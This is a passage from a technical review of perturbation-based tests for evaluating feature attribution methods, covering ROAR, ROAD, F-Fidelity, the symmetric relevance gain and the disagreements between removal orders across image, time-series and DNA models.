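In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences across four public datasets, two network designs and five attribution methods. They overwrote each series 2% at a time until half of it had been replaced, and computed the unweighted ABPC. Their replacements included random noise, a local average, reversed signs and nine constants between −2 and 2.

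On one dataset of two classes, FordB, the better attribution methods had clearly positive results for many series in class 1, while the results for class 0 clustered around zero. An average over both classes would have hidden this. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the difference between the classes. With the penalty at full strength, the formula for two classes is

$$\mathrm{ABPC}_{\text{adjusted}} = \overline{\mathrm{ABPC}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\mathrm{ABPC}_1 - \mathrm{ABPC}_0\right|.$$

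If the two classes are equally large, the adjusted result is the lower of the two class results. On the FordA dataset, with one of the networks and zeros as the replacement, occlusion had an average ABPC of 0.205 but an adjusted result of about zero. It must therefore have scored about zero on one class and about 0.41 on the other, so the test provided almost no information about half of the data. The adjustment also lowered the result for integrated gradients from 0.173 to zero.

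Replacing features with zeros or local averages often produced the highest average results, but much of that advantage disappeared after the adjustment. A constant of 0.5 often did best on the two Ford datasets by the adjusted measure, while negative constants mostly gave results below zero. The penalty was smaller on a dataset with seven classes, but there it averages over all pairs of classes, which can hide a problem with one of them.

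Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Another possible explanation is that a classifier recognises one class by a pattern and the other by the absence of that pattern. The second class would then have no pattern to remove, so its score would hardly change in any removal test. The adjusted score cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, 2025), a follow-up, uses synthetic series in which the locations of the distinguishing features are known, and compares removal tests with these locations for each class.

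Experimenters can at least report results for each class separately. Baer and colleagues also suggest testing each input with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed letting the model get used to the holes. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute the attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
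2. In each image, replace the most relevant 10% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
6. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

In every image used to train the new network, the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, so images with this replacement no longer differ from the training data. If the network still cannot classify them, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack. Lower accuracy therefore indicates a better attribution.

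Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random ranking on all three collections and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat random.

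An experiment with artificial data was meant to show why retraining is necessary. Each input had 16 features, generated as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, $z$ and $\eta$ are random numbers, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. The label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 other features first, as the worst possible attribution would. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the test made a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

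However, the original model does use those 12 features. All 16 features contain the same disturbance, $\eta$, and the 12 without a signal help the model estimate it and subtract it from the other four. Overwriting them stops the model from cancelling the disturbance, so its accuracy falls. A retrained model can instead cancel most of it by comparing the remaining four features with one another. The early drop without retraining therefore reflects the original model's real reliance on the 12 features, while the level curve with retraining shows that the data allow a new model to do about as well without them.

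Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the attribution explains. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, the features may have been useless, or other features may contain the same information. If other features do contain it, accuracy should fall sharply once the last of those features is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

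### Holes that reveal the class

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how this affects the test in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

They give the example of a classifier that sorts images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new network can then classify the images by the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution scores badly on the test.

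To describe this in general, let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the altered image and $M$ the mask, a list that records which pixels the test removed. The mutual information $I(C; x')$ measures how much the altered image reveals about the class. If the classes are left and right and equally common, it is one bit when the image reveals the class completely and zero when it reveals nothing. Rong and colleagues split it into three parts:

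$$I(C; x') = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The left side of the equation largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature information is what we learn about the class from the altered image if we already know the mask. Mask information is what we learn about the class from the mask alone. The mitigator is what we would still learn about the class from the mask after seeing the altered image.

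In the left-or-right example, the feature information is 0 and the mask information is 1 bit. A grey hole shows which pixels are missing, so knowing the mask adds nothing and the mitigator is 0. The altered image therefore reveals $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, which is the whole answer. If the test could fill the hole so well that nobody could see where it had been, learning the mask would add 1 bit, so the mitigator would be 1 bit. The image would then reveal $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

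Rong and colleagues treat feature information as the quantity the test should measure, but it can also mislead. Suppose an attribution marks an empty strip of background beside the object, so the object stays visible, and suppose the mask alone reveals the class. The object then adds no information about the class, so the feature information is zero, just as it would be if the attribution had removed all the evidence.

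The leak was large in CIFAR-10, a real dataset of small colour photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, it classified almost 80% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They also trained a small network to spot which pixels had been replaced by the mean colour, and it made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

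The leak raises the accuracy of a retrained network, which counts against the attribution under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one that uses noisy copies came last under MoRF and first under LeRF, as one would expect, since its masks reveal so much.

### Remove and debias

Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If $D_p$ is the sum of the values of the direct neighbours of pixel $p$, and $G_p$ the sum for the diagonal ones, the new value is

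$$x_p = \frac{D_p}{6} + \frac{G_p}{12}.$$

For example, if the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.5. Some neighbours may also be missing, so the method sets up one such equation for every removed pixel and solves them together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

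Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, in both removal orders. The table gives the rank correlations between these rankings.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
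| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods, so ROAD skips it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage through the masks caused much of the disagreement between the two orders. Leakage can explain the result with retraining, but a model that hasn't been retrained has had no chance to learn to use the masks, so the rise from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining more likely comes from a smaller distribution shift. Agreement between the orders doesn't prove that either ranking is correct. Rong and colleagues also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one attribution may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

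ROAD removes very little information when the removed pixels are scattered, because a pixel that still has most of its neighbours is nearly restored by their average. A large compact hole has no original pixels near its centre, so ROAD can fill the centre only with a smooth blend of colours from the edge. An attribution can therefore score better under ROAD just by marking compact regions.

### Compact and scattered holes

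The shape of the removed region also affects results under ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from bird photographs, one by one or as a single rectangle. Neither method uses information about the model. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
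| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is by far the better attribution. When individual pixels are missing, their neighbours still show most of the picture, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

Song and colleagues then smoothed heatmaps from several attribution methods and controls, either by blurring them or by giving each pixel the highest value in its neighbourhood. They compared smoothed and original heatmaps in 81 cases across three datasets. Under ROAR, blurring improved the result in 76 cases and the neighbourhood maximum in 74. Under ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so filling in the removed pixels from their surroundings did not solve the problem.

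The smoothing uses neither the image nor the model, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the model to the heatmap. Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which processing removes all such information and still improves the ROAR result. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. The attribution selects the first flip for half of the models and the second for the other half. If processing changes the attribution so that it always selects the first flip, ROAR always removes the feature that equals the label and gives a perfect result, but the attribution no longer depends on the model.

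Some of the improvement from blurring may be legitimate, because averaging neighbouring values can reduce noise in a heatmap and so produce a better ranking from the same information. The comparison of random pixels and rectangles is stronger evidence against ROAR, since neither ranking contained any information about the model.

Without any smoothing, the roughness of the masks also accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between attribution methods, in each dataset and at each level of removal. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the masks alongside ROAR results.

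### Evidence that survives the removal

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) question the surprising finding that integrated gradients does worse than random. An attribution does well on ROAR only if removing its top features leaves little for a new network to learn from. But the original network may have ignored some useful features. An attribution that correctly gives these features low relevance does badly, because the new network learns to use them.

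Cai and colleagues single out features with negative relevance. MoRF with a signed ranking removes these features last, so the strongest evidence against the class is still in the image after 90% of the pixels have been removed. In one of their examples, a photograph labelled "kite", some of this evidence lies on the object itself, and a new network can use it to recognise the class.

Part of an object can have negative relevance because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose two classes have equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the correct class's logit and 2 to the other's. The feature then lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.27, although it raises that class's logit. An attribution for the probability should therefore give the feature negative relevance, even though it's useful for recognising the class.

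One remedy is to rank the features by absolute relevance, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. Hooker and colleagues had earlier squared the relevances, which produces the same ranking, and found that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation went from worse than random to slightly better. The signs of the relevances therefore seem to explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

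Cai and colleagues' other remedy, keep and retrain (KEAR), is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain the model. High accuracy then counts in the attribution's favour. KEAR does not require the attribution to find every useful feature in the data. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this but found that it barely distinguished between attribution methods.

To save time, Cai and colleagues also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which briefly continues training the original network. The fastest version, KAFT-C, adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class outputs. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is 100 times faster than KEAR. It also stays closer to the model that the attribution explains, because the other layers don't change. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the features with the largest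 absolute relevance first and fine-tunes the same layer. The area between the two accuracy curves combines the results of both tests, and a larger area is better.

On three small image datasets, the tests that kept the top features always ranked integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and the gradient. Under ROAR, it ranged from first of the three methods on one dataset to last on another. The table shows the combined results on ImageNet for a convolutional network and a transformer.

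| Attribution method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to do best on the small datasets because of its theoretical basis, and they treat its success there as support for their tests. This is partly circular, since such tests are used to find out which attribution is better. The comparison also favours integrated gradients because its baseline is the value the test substitutes for removed pixels, whereas the gradient and SmoothGrad are local attributions. Integrated gradients did poorly on the transformer, which gives more reason to trust the tests because it went against the expectation. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled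 out along the straight path from the baseline, or that the gradient was close to zero along much of it.

Even when the top features are kept, the shape of the masked regions can reveal the class, and under KEAR the extra accuracy makes the attribution look better. Freezing all but the final layer should limit how much the network can learn from these shapes.

Cai and colleagues also criticise ROAD for replacing pixels with something other than the attribution's baseline. If integrated gradients explains how an image differs from a black one, filling the holes with neighbouring colours tests a different comparison. Filling them with the baseline avoids this mismatch but leaves visible holes that a more natural filling would hide.

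### Fine-tuning on random holes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a compromise between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it for every attribution. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, and use that copy to test every attribution method. The copy adapts to missing features, but it cannot learn to infer the class from which features are missing, because the random choice is unrelated to the class.

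The test itself also keeps the holes similar to those in the fine-tuning. It takes the $s$ highest-ranked features and removes a random share $\alpha$ of them, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the whole input, the limit used in fine-tuning. For an input with $d$ features, the share it actually removes is

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right).$$

With 1,000 features, $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 400$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test would, without the limit, remove 200 features. The limit allows only 100, so $\alpha^{+}$ is 0.25. The test repeats the removal with different random choices and records the average loss of accuracy. A second version removes features from the rest of the ranking in the same way.

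Zheng and colleagues checked the method on attributions whose correct order they knew. They took a heatmap they assumed to be good and added increasing amounts of noise, which gave six versions from best to worst. The table shows how well the tests recovered this order when they removed the most relevant pixels. In the paper's convention, −1 is perfect, and a positive value means that the test tended to rank noisier heatmaps higher. R-Fidelity is an older test that removes random subsets in a similar way but does not fine-tune the model. GradCAM is an attribution method that produces coarse, smooth heatmaps from a network's internal activity.

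| Images and heatmap | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four cases. On these images, most of the benefit therefore came from removing fewer features and choosing them at random. Fine-tuning made a difference only for GradCAM on CIFAR-100, where even F-Fidelity was far from perfect. When the four tests removed the least relevant pixels instead, they all recovered the correct order in every case.

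Fine-tuning helped more with sensor readings from a boiler. The difficult test there was removing the least relevant features, for which a perfect score is 1. Plain removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86.

These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect noise in a heatmap. They are weaker evidence that it can compare two different attribution methods, whose heatmaps may differ in smoothness or rely on different baselines. The test also provides little evidence about whether the top features would be enough on their own, because it limits how much of the input can be removed. With $\beta = 0.1$, at least 90% always remains.

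Zheng and colleagues also use the test to estimate how many features matter most. They assume that the features fall into tiers, with equal influence within each tier, that the attribution ranks the tiers correctly and that the fine-tuned model can handle the missing features. Under these assumptions, the loss of accuracy rises with $s$ until $s$ reaches the size of the top tier. Once $s$ is past that size and large enough for the limit to apply, the loss falls because a growing share of the randomly removed features comes from less important tiers.

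Zheng and colleagues recommend choosing a test after measuring how much the model's accuracy falls when random features are missing. If accuracy falls sharply, as it often does with images and time series, they advise using F-Fidelity. If it hardly changes, plain removal is enough, as it was in their experiments with two text datasets.

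## Why the two orders can rank attribution methods differently

MoRF and LeRF often rank different attribution methods best, even when the model isn't retrained and so can't learn from the shape of the removed regions. If both orders measured faithfulness, a method that did well in one should usually do well in the other.

### Opposite rankings on small photographs

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this disagreement on a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. They explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values based on DeepLIFT) and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP that gives only positive relevances). They used an edge detector as a control. They replaced up to 100 of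 the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset mean or random colours, and compared each AOPC with the average AOPC of 100 random orders.

Under MoRF, gradient × input ranked first when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. Under LeRF, the ranking was reversed and was the same for both replacements. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last. The edge detector, a control that ignores the network, therefore beat most of the attributions.

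Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two effects. Edge-like heatmaps give low relevance to large flat areas, such as clear sky, so LeRF removes these areas first. Overwriting part of such an area with an average colour removes little information, so these heatmaps score well whether or not they reflect the network. MoRF with the mean colour puts these heatmaps at a disadvantage, because overwriting the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible.

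The other effect occurs when the ranking is signed, because LeRF then removes evidence against the class first. This should raise the score, but the network had already given 59% of the images a probability of at least 0.99, so their scores could barely rise. The two signed methods, gradient × input and DeepSHAP, did worse than random under LeRF, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images that the network had classified less confidently, with probabilities up to about 0.8.

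Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters, with each image as a rater:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean colour, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had ranked low on most images. LeRF never exceeded 0.28. A method's average over 10,000 images can therefore be very precise and still be a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image.

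For each method, they also correlated the AOPCs from the two orders across images. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP, and they took this spread as a sign that the orders measure different things. A large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so if they correlated the raw values, even DeepSHAP's high correlation means that the images on which it did well in one order were mostly those on which it did badly in the other. This is probably because some predictions are fragile whichever pixels one removes.

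The study covered a single network and dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong.

### The area under the random curve

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for the source of the disagreement by varying the test itself. They took 100 random ImageNet images and divided them into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions. They used two ResNet50 networks that differed only in their training, and five replacement methods:

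- the mean colour of the dataset;
- pixels from a random training image;
- a single colour drawn from the image itself;
- a classical inpainting algorithm that fills a hole from the surrounding pixels;
- inpainting with a diffusion model, a modern image generator.

In each of the resulting 40 set-ups, they ranked LRP, integrated gradients, gradient × input, the size of the gradient (with and without averaging over noisy copies), and a random order. They got 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF, so anyone promoting a method could choose a set-up that favoured it. The table shows how three of the methods ranked for two of the replacements.

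| Place | Training image, MoRF | Training image, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient size | Gradient size | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient size | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient size |

MoRF with the diffusion model agrees with LeRF with training images, and the other two columns also agree with each other. Blücher and colleagues explain this with the perturbation curve for random removal. Let $A_{\text{MoRF}}$ and $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ be the areas under an attribution's two curves, where the score is a probability and the share of regions removed runs from 0 to 1. Let $R$ be the expected area for a random order. $R$ depends on the network, the regions and the replacement method, but not on any attribution. An attribution's improvement over random, which they call its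 relevance gain, is

$$\text{MRG} = R - A_{\text{MoRF}} \le R, \qquad \text{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - R \le 1 - R.$$

Both limits hold because an area cannot be below 0 or above 1. (The directions printed beside the paper's formulas for the two areas are the wrong way round. A good attribution has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area, as the gains imply.)

Suppose the replacement is so disruptive that the score collapses after a few random removals, and $R$ is 0.1. Even a perfect attribution can then gain at most 0.1 under MoRF. All the methods' MoRF curves fall in a narrow band, where small chance differences can determine the ranking, while LeRF has a range of up to 0.9 in which to separate them. If the replacement is gentle and $R$ is 0.8, MoRF has a range of up to 0.8 and LeRF only 0.2.

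Pixels from another training image gave a low $R$ because the network received contradictory pieces of two photographs, while the diffusion model gave the highest $R$. The test could therefore best distinguish the methods in the two table columns headed by LRP.

The measurements support this account. The average distance between the methods' curves correlated with $R$ at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF. When Blücher and colleagues sorted the set-ups by $R$, the MoRF rankings agreed completely at the high end, and the LeRF rankings agreed best in the middle. At the low end, the random order beat established methods under both MoRF and LeRF, so LeRF separates the methods most where the network copes worst with the altered images.

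Blücher and colleagues also use $R$ to judge how reliable a replacement method is, since a high value means that the network can still recognise the original class from what is left. $R$ depended most on the replacement method and least on the shape of the regions. Looking at the altered images is not enough to judge $R$. Flat patches of the mean colour look equally unnatural to a person whichever network receives the image, but one of the two ResNet50 networks had learned to ignore them because its training images were heavily altered.

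A high $R$ can also mean that the replacement puts the removed information back, so it is not always a good sign. When Samek and colleagues blurred patches of photographs, the score hardly fell, which would give a high $R$ even though the test had removed very little information. A diffusion model could also redraw a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog.

### The symmetric relevance gain

The remedy that Blücher and colleagues propose is to add the two gains:

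$$\text{SRG} = \text{MRG} + \text{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}.$$

$R$ cancels, and the upper limit becomes $R + (1 - R) = 1$ for every replacement method. This symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the unweighted ABPC for a complete run. Blücher and colleagues divide by the number of regions rather than by one more than that number, which makes the values 4% higher with 25 regions but doesn't change the ranking.

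Suppose an attribution has a MoRF area of 0.1 and a LeRF area of 0.5 under a harsh replacement with $R = 0.2$. Its gains are then 0.1 under MoRF and 0.3 under LeRF. If the areas are 0.5 and 0.9 under a gentle replacement with $R = 0.8$, the gains are 0.3 and 0.1. The gain under each order changes by a factor of three between the two tests, but the sum of the gains, the SRG, is 0.4 in both.

The algebra does not guarantee such stability, because both areas still depend on the replacement method and the gap between them could change with it. In the experiment, the gap changed little. The 40 set-ups produced only 7 different rankings by SRG, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. For LRP, the variance across the set-ups was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain, 0.0128 for the LeRF gain and 0.0005 for their sum, which implies a correlation of about −0.98 between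 the two gains. The random curve moved up and down between LRP's two curves, while the distance between those two curves stayed nearly the same.

### Final scores and matched replacements

In a final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used the standard ResNet50 with 25 regions and the classical inpainting algorithm. They added three methods that themselves work by replacing regions. PredDiff measures the effect of removing one region from the complete image, ArchAttribute measures the effect of adding one region to an image with everything else removed, and Shapley values average a region's effect over all the stages in between.

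| Attribution method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same inpainting as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, same inpainting | 0.33 |
| Gradient size, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Gradient size | 0.25 |
| ArchAttribute, same inpainting | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

It makes sense that Shapley values lead, because they account for every stage from the complete image to the empty one, and a removal run passes through the same stages. PredDiff covers only the first step of such a run, and ArchAttribute only the last. But Shapley values take many model evaluations, whereas LRP needs one backward pass.

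Shapley values also had an advantage when they were computed with the same replacement method as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed them with four replacement methods and ran the test with each one. The next table shows how much lower the SRG was when the two methods differed than when they matched.

| Test replaces regions with | Shapley: mean colour | Shapley: training image | Shapley: colour from the image | Shapley: inpainting |
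|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training image | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

Matching gave the best result in three of the four tests and was only slightly behind in the other. Results were similar for the MoRF gain alone, where a mismatched version did best in one of the four tests, by 0.0007.

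Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values still beat LRP, by 0.40 to 0.35, with the worst-matched replacement. Shapley values therefore come first even with a poor match, but matching accounts for 0.07 of the 0.12 gap between their best version and LRP.

The same consideration applies to integrated gradients, which surprised Blücher and colleagues by scoring below the plain gradient. They used only a baseline of zero, while the test in the table filled the removed regions by inpainting, so the attribution and the test compared the original image with different inputs. In another of their tests, which used 500 regions and replaced removed ones with the mean colour, integrated gradients did better than the gradient. Image networks usually receive standardized pixels, for which zero is the mean colour, so the baseline and the replacement probably matched in that test.

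### Whether a stable ranking is a correct one

Tomsett and colleagues borrow a rule from psychological testing that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone isn't enough. The seven rankings show that SRG depends much less on the replacement method than either order does alone, but they can't reveal an error shared by all 40 set-ups.

One possible explanation is that Blücher and colleagues averaged signed pixel relevances within each region, so positive and negative values could cancel. When they took absolute values instead, the score for gradient × input rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Another possible explanation is that LeRF gives better scores to heatmaps that mark flat areas as irrelevant, and adding the MoRF gain does not remove this advantage.

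A single number such as the SRG can also hide what an attribution is good at if its gains over a random order differ between MoRF and LeRF. The two gains are always equal when the score is a plain sum of contributions, because the MoRF and LeRF curves then mirror each other. In the credit example, a random order gives an average curve of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, whose mean is 2. The MoRF curve has a mean of −0.2 and the LeRF curve a mean of 4.2, so both gains are 2.2. The gains can differ when features interact or when the score is a probability close to 0 or 1. An attribution might then get its whole SRG from LeRF by finding regions the network can do without, while doing no better than random at finding the regions the network needs.

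Results from *StoneXAI-Net*, a system that detects kidney stones in CT scans, come close to this. The study tested Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better). Each gain below is the difference from the study's random control.

| Method | Deletion area | Gain | Insertion area | Gain | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.947 | | 0.691 | | |
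| Grad-CAM | 0.796 | 0.151 | 0.715 | 0.024 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.883 | 0.064 | 0.835 | 0.144 | 0.208 |

Integrated gradients has the higher sum, but the sum hides that Grad-CAM gained more than twice as much as integrated gradients under deletion and almost nothing under insertion. A user who wants to know which parts of the scan the prediction depends on would choose Grad-CAM.

Some of this disagreement may come from how pixels were replaced rather than the order of removal. If both tests had filled in pixels the same way and run to the end, the two random areas should have been about equal, but they were 0.947 and 0.691. *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a study of brain scans, found a smaller disagreement when comparing heatmaps from different layers of one network. Layer 4 had the best deletion area, but layer 1 beat it on insertion, 0.919 to 0.887.

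Experimenters can avoid the problem by reporting both gains next to their sum. The only extra work is a set of random runs to estimate $R$.

### Different networks and datasets

The 40 set-ups of Blücher and colleagues varied the replacement method thoroughly but covered only one dataset and one network design. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied both the dataset and the network. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs). It uses 13 combinations of network and dataset, each in both orders, giving 26 test cases, and measures the fall in the network's accuracy rather than in its score.

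They then compared the rankings of the eight methods and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

| Rankings compared | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Two networks, same dataset and order | 2 of 18 |
| Two datasets, same network and order | 5 of 18 |
| MoRF and LeRF, same network and dataset | 0 of 9 |

The rankings hardly changed between later stages of a network's training, so they were not simply random. Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD's noisy linear filling on two of the networks, in both orders, and again found no strong correlation. They present this as a failure of ROAD, but it does not contradict the results of Rong and colleagues, whose reported correlation of 0.58 between the two orders without retraining would also count as weak by this standard.

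To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues give each method a strength $\kappa$. The difference between two strengths represents the logarithm of the odds that one method beats the other:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)},$$

where the probability is the share of test cases that method $p$ wins. Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The gradient scored −0.05 and LRP −0.22, and deconvolution was last with −3.97. The gap between the top two is small, equivalent to winning about 56% of test cases. The gap between gradient × input and LRP is equivalent to winning about 93%.

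This is nearly the reverse of the ranking by Blücher and colleagues, in which LRP led these methods and gradient × input came last. Positive and negative scores cancelling within large regions probably hurt gradient × input in their final test. But they report that the gradient also beat integrated gradients with 5,000 small regions, so region size cannot explain the whole reversal. The name "LRP" also covers several rules. Tomsett and colleagues note that one version of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input under certain conditions, so the gap between the two depends on which version a study uses.

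Duan and colleagues hope that biases from individual test cases will partly cancel out over a large and varied collection, but this works only for biases that differ between cases. Their leaderboard also weights MoRF and LeRF equally, so like SRG it can hide the fact that a method is good in only one order. They did not compute the gap between the two curves, so it is unknown whether SRG would be as consistent across their networks and datasets as it was across replacement methods.

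### When the random order wins

Removal tests on DNA show why the random curve matters even when deletion and insertion agree. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five attribution methods on three models that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA, covering five proteins. For both deletion and insertion, they replaced missing letters with N, which stands for an unknown letter.

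On one of the models, integrated gradients generally had the best areas under the curve in both tests. For one protein, CTCF, in silico mutagenesis instead had the best average curves in both tests. This method changes one letter of the sequence at a time and records the effect.

In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) re-examined the five proteins with their own fine-tuned copies of the other two models. For CTCF, a sequence of only Ns still scored 0.596, above the threshold for predicting that the protein binds. When they masked letters in order of integrated gradients, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 letters, then rose to 0.767 after 128. Masking 32 letters at random instead lowered the score to 0.401.

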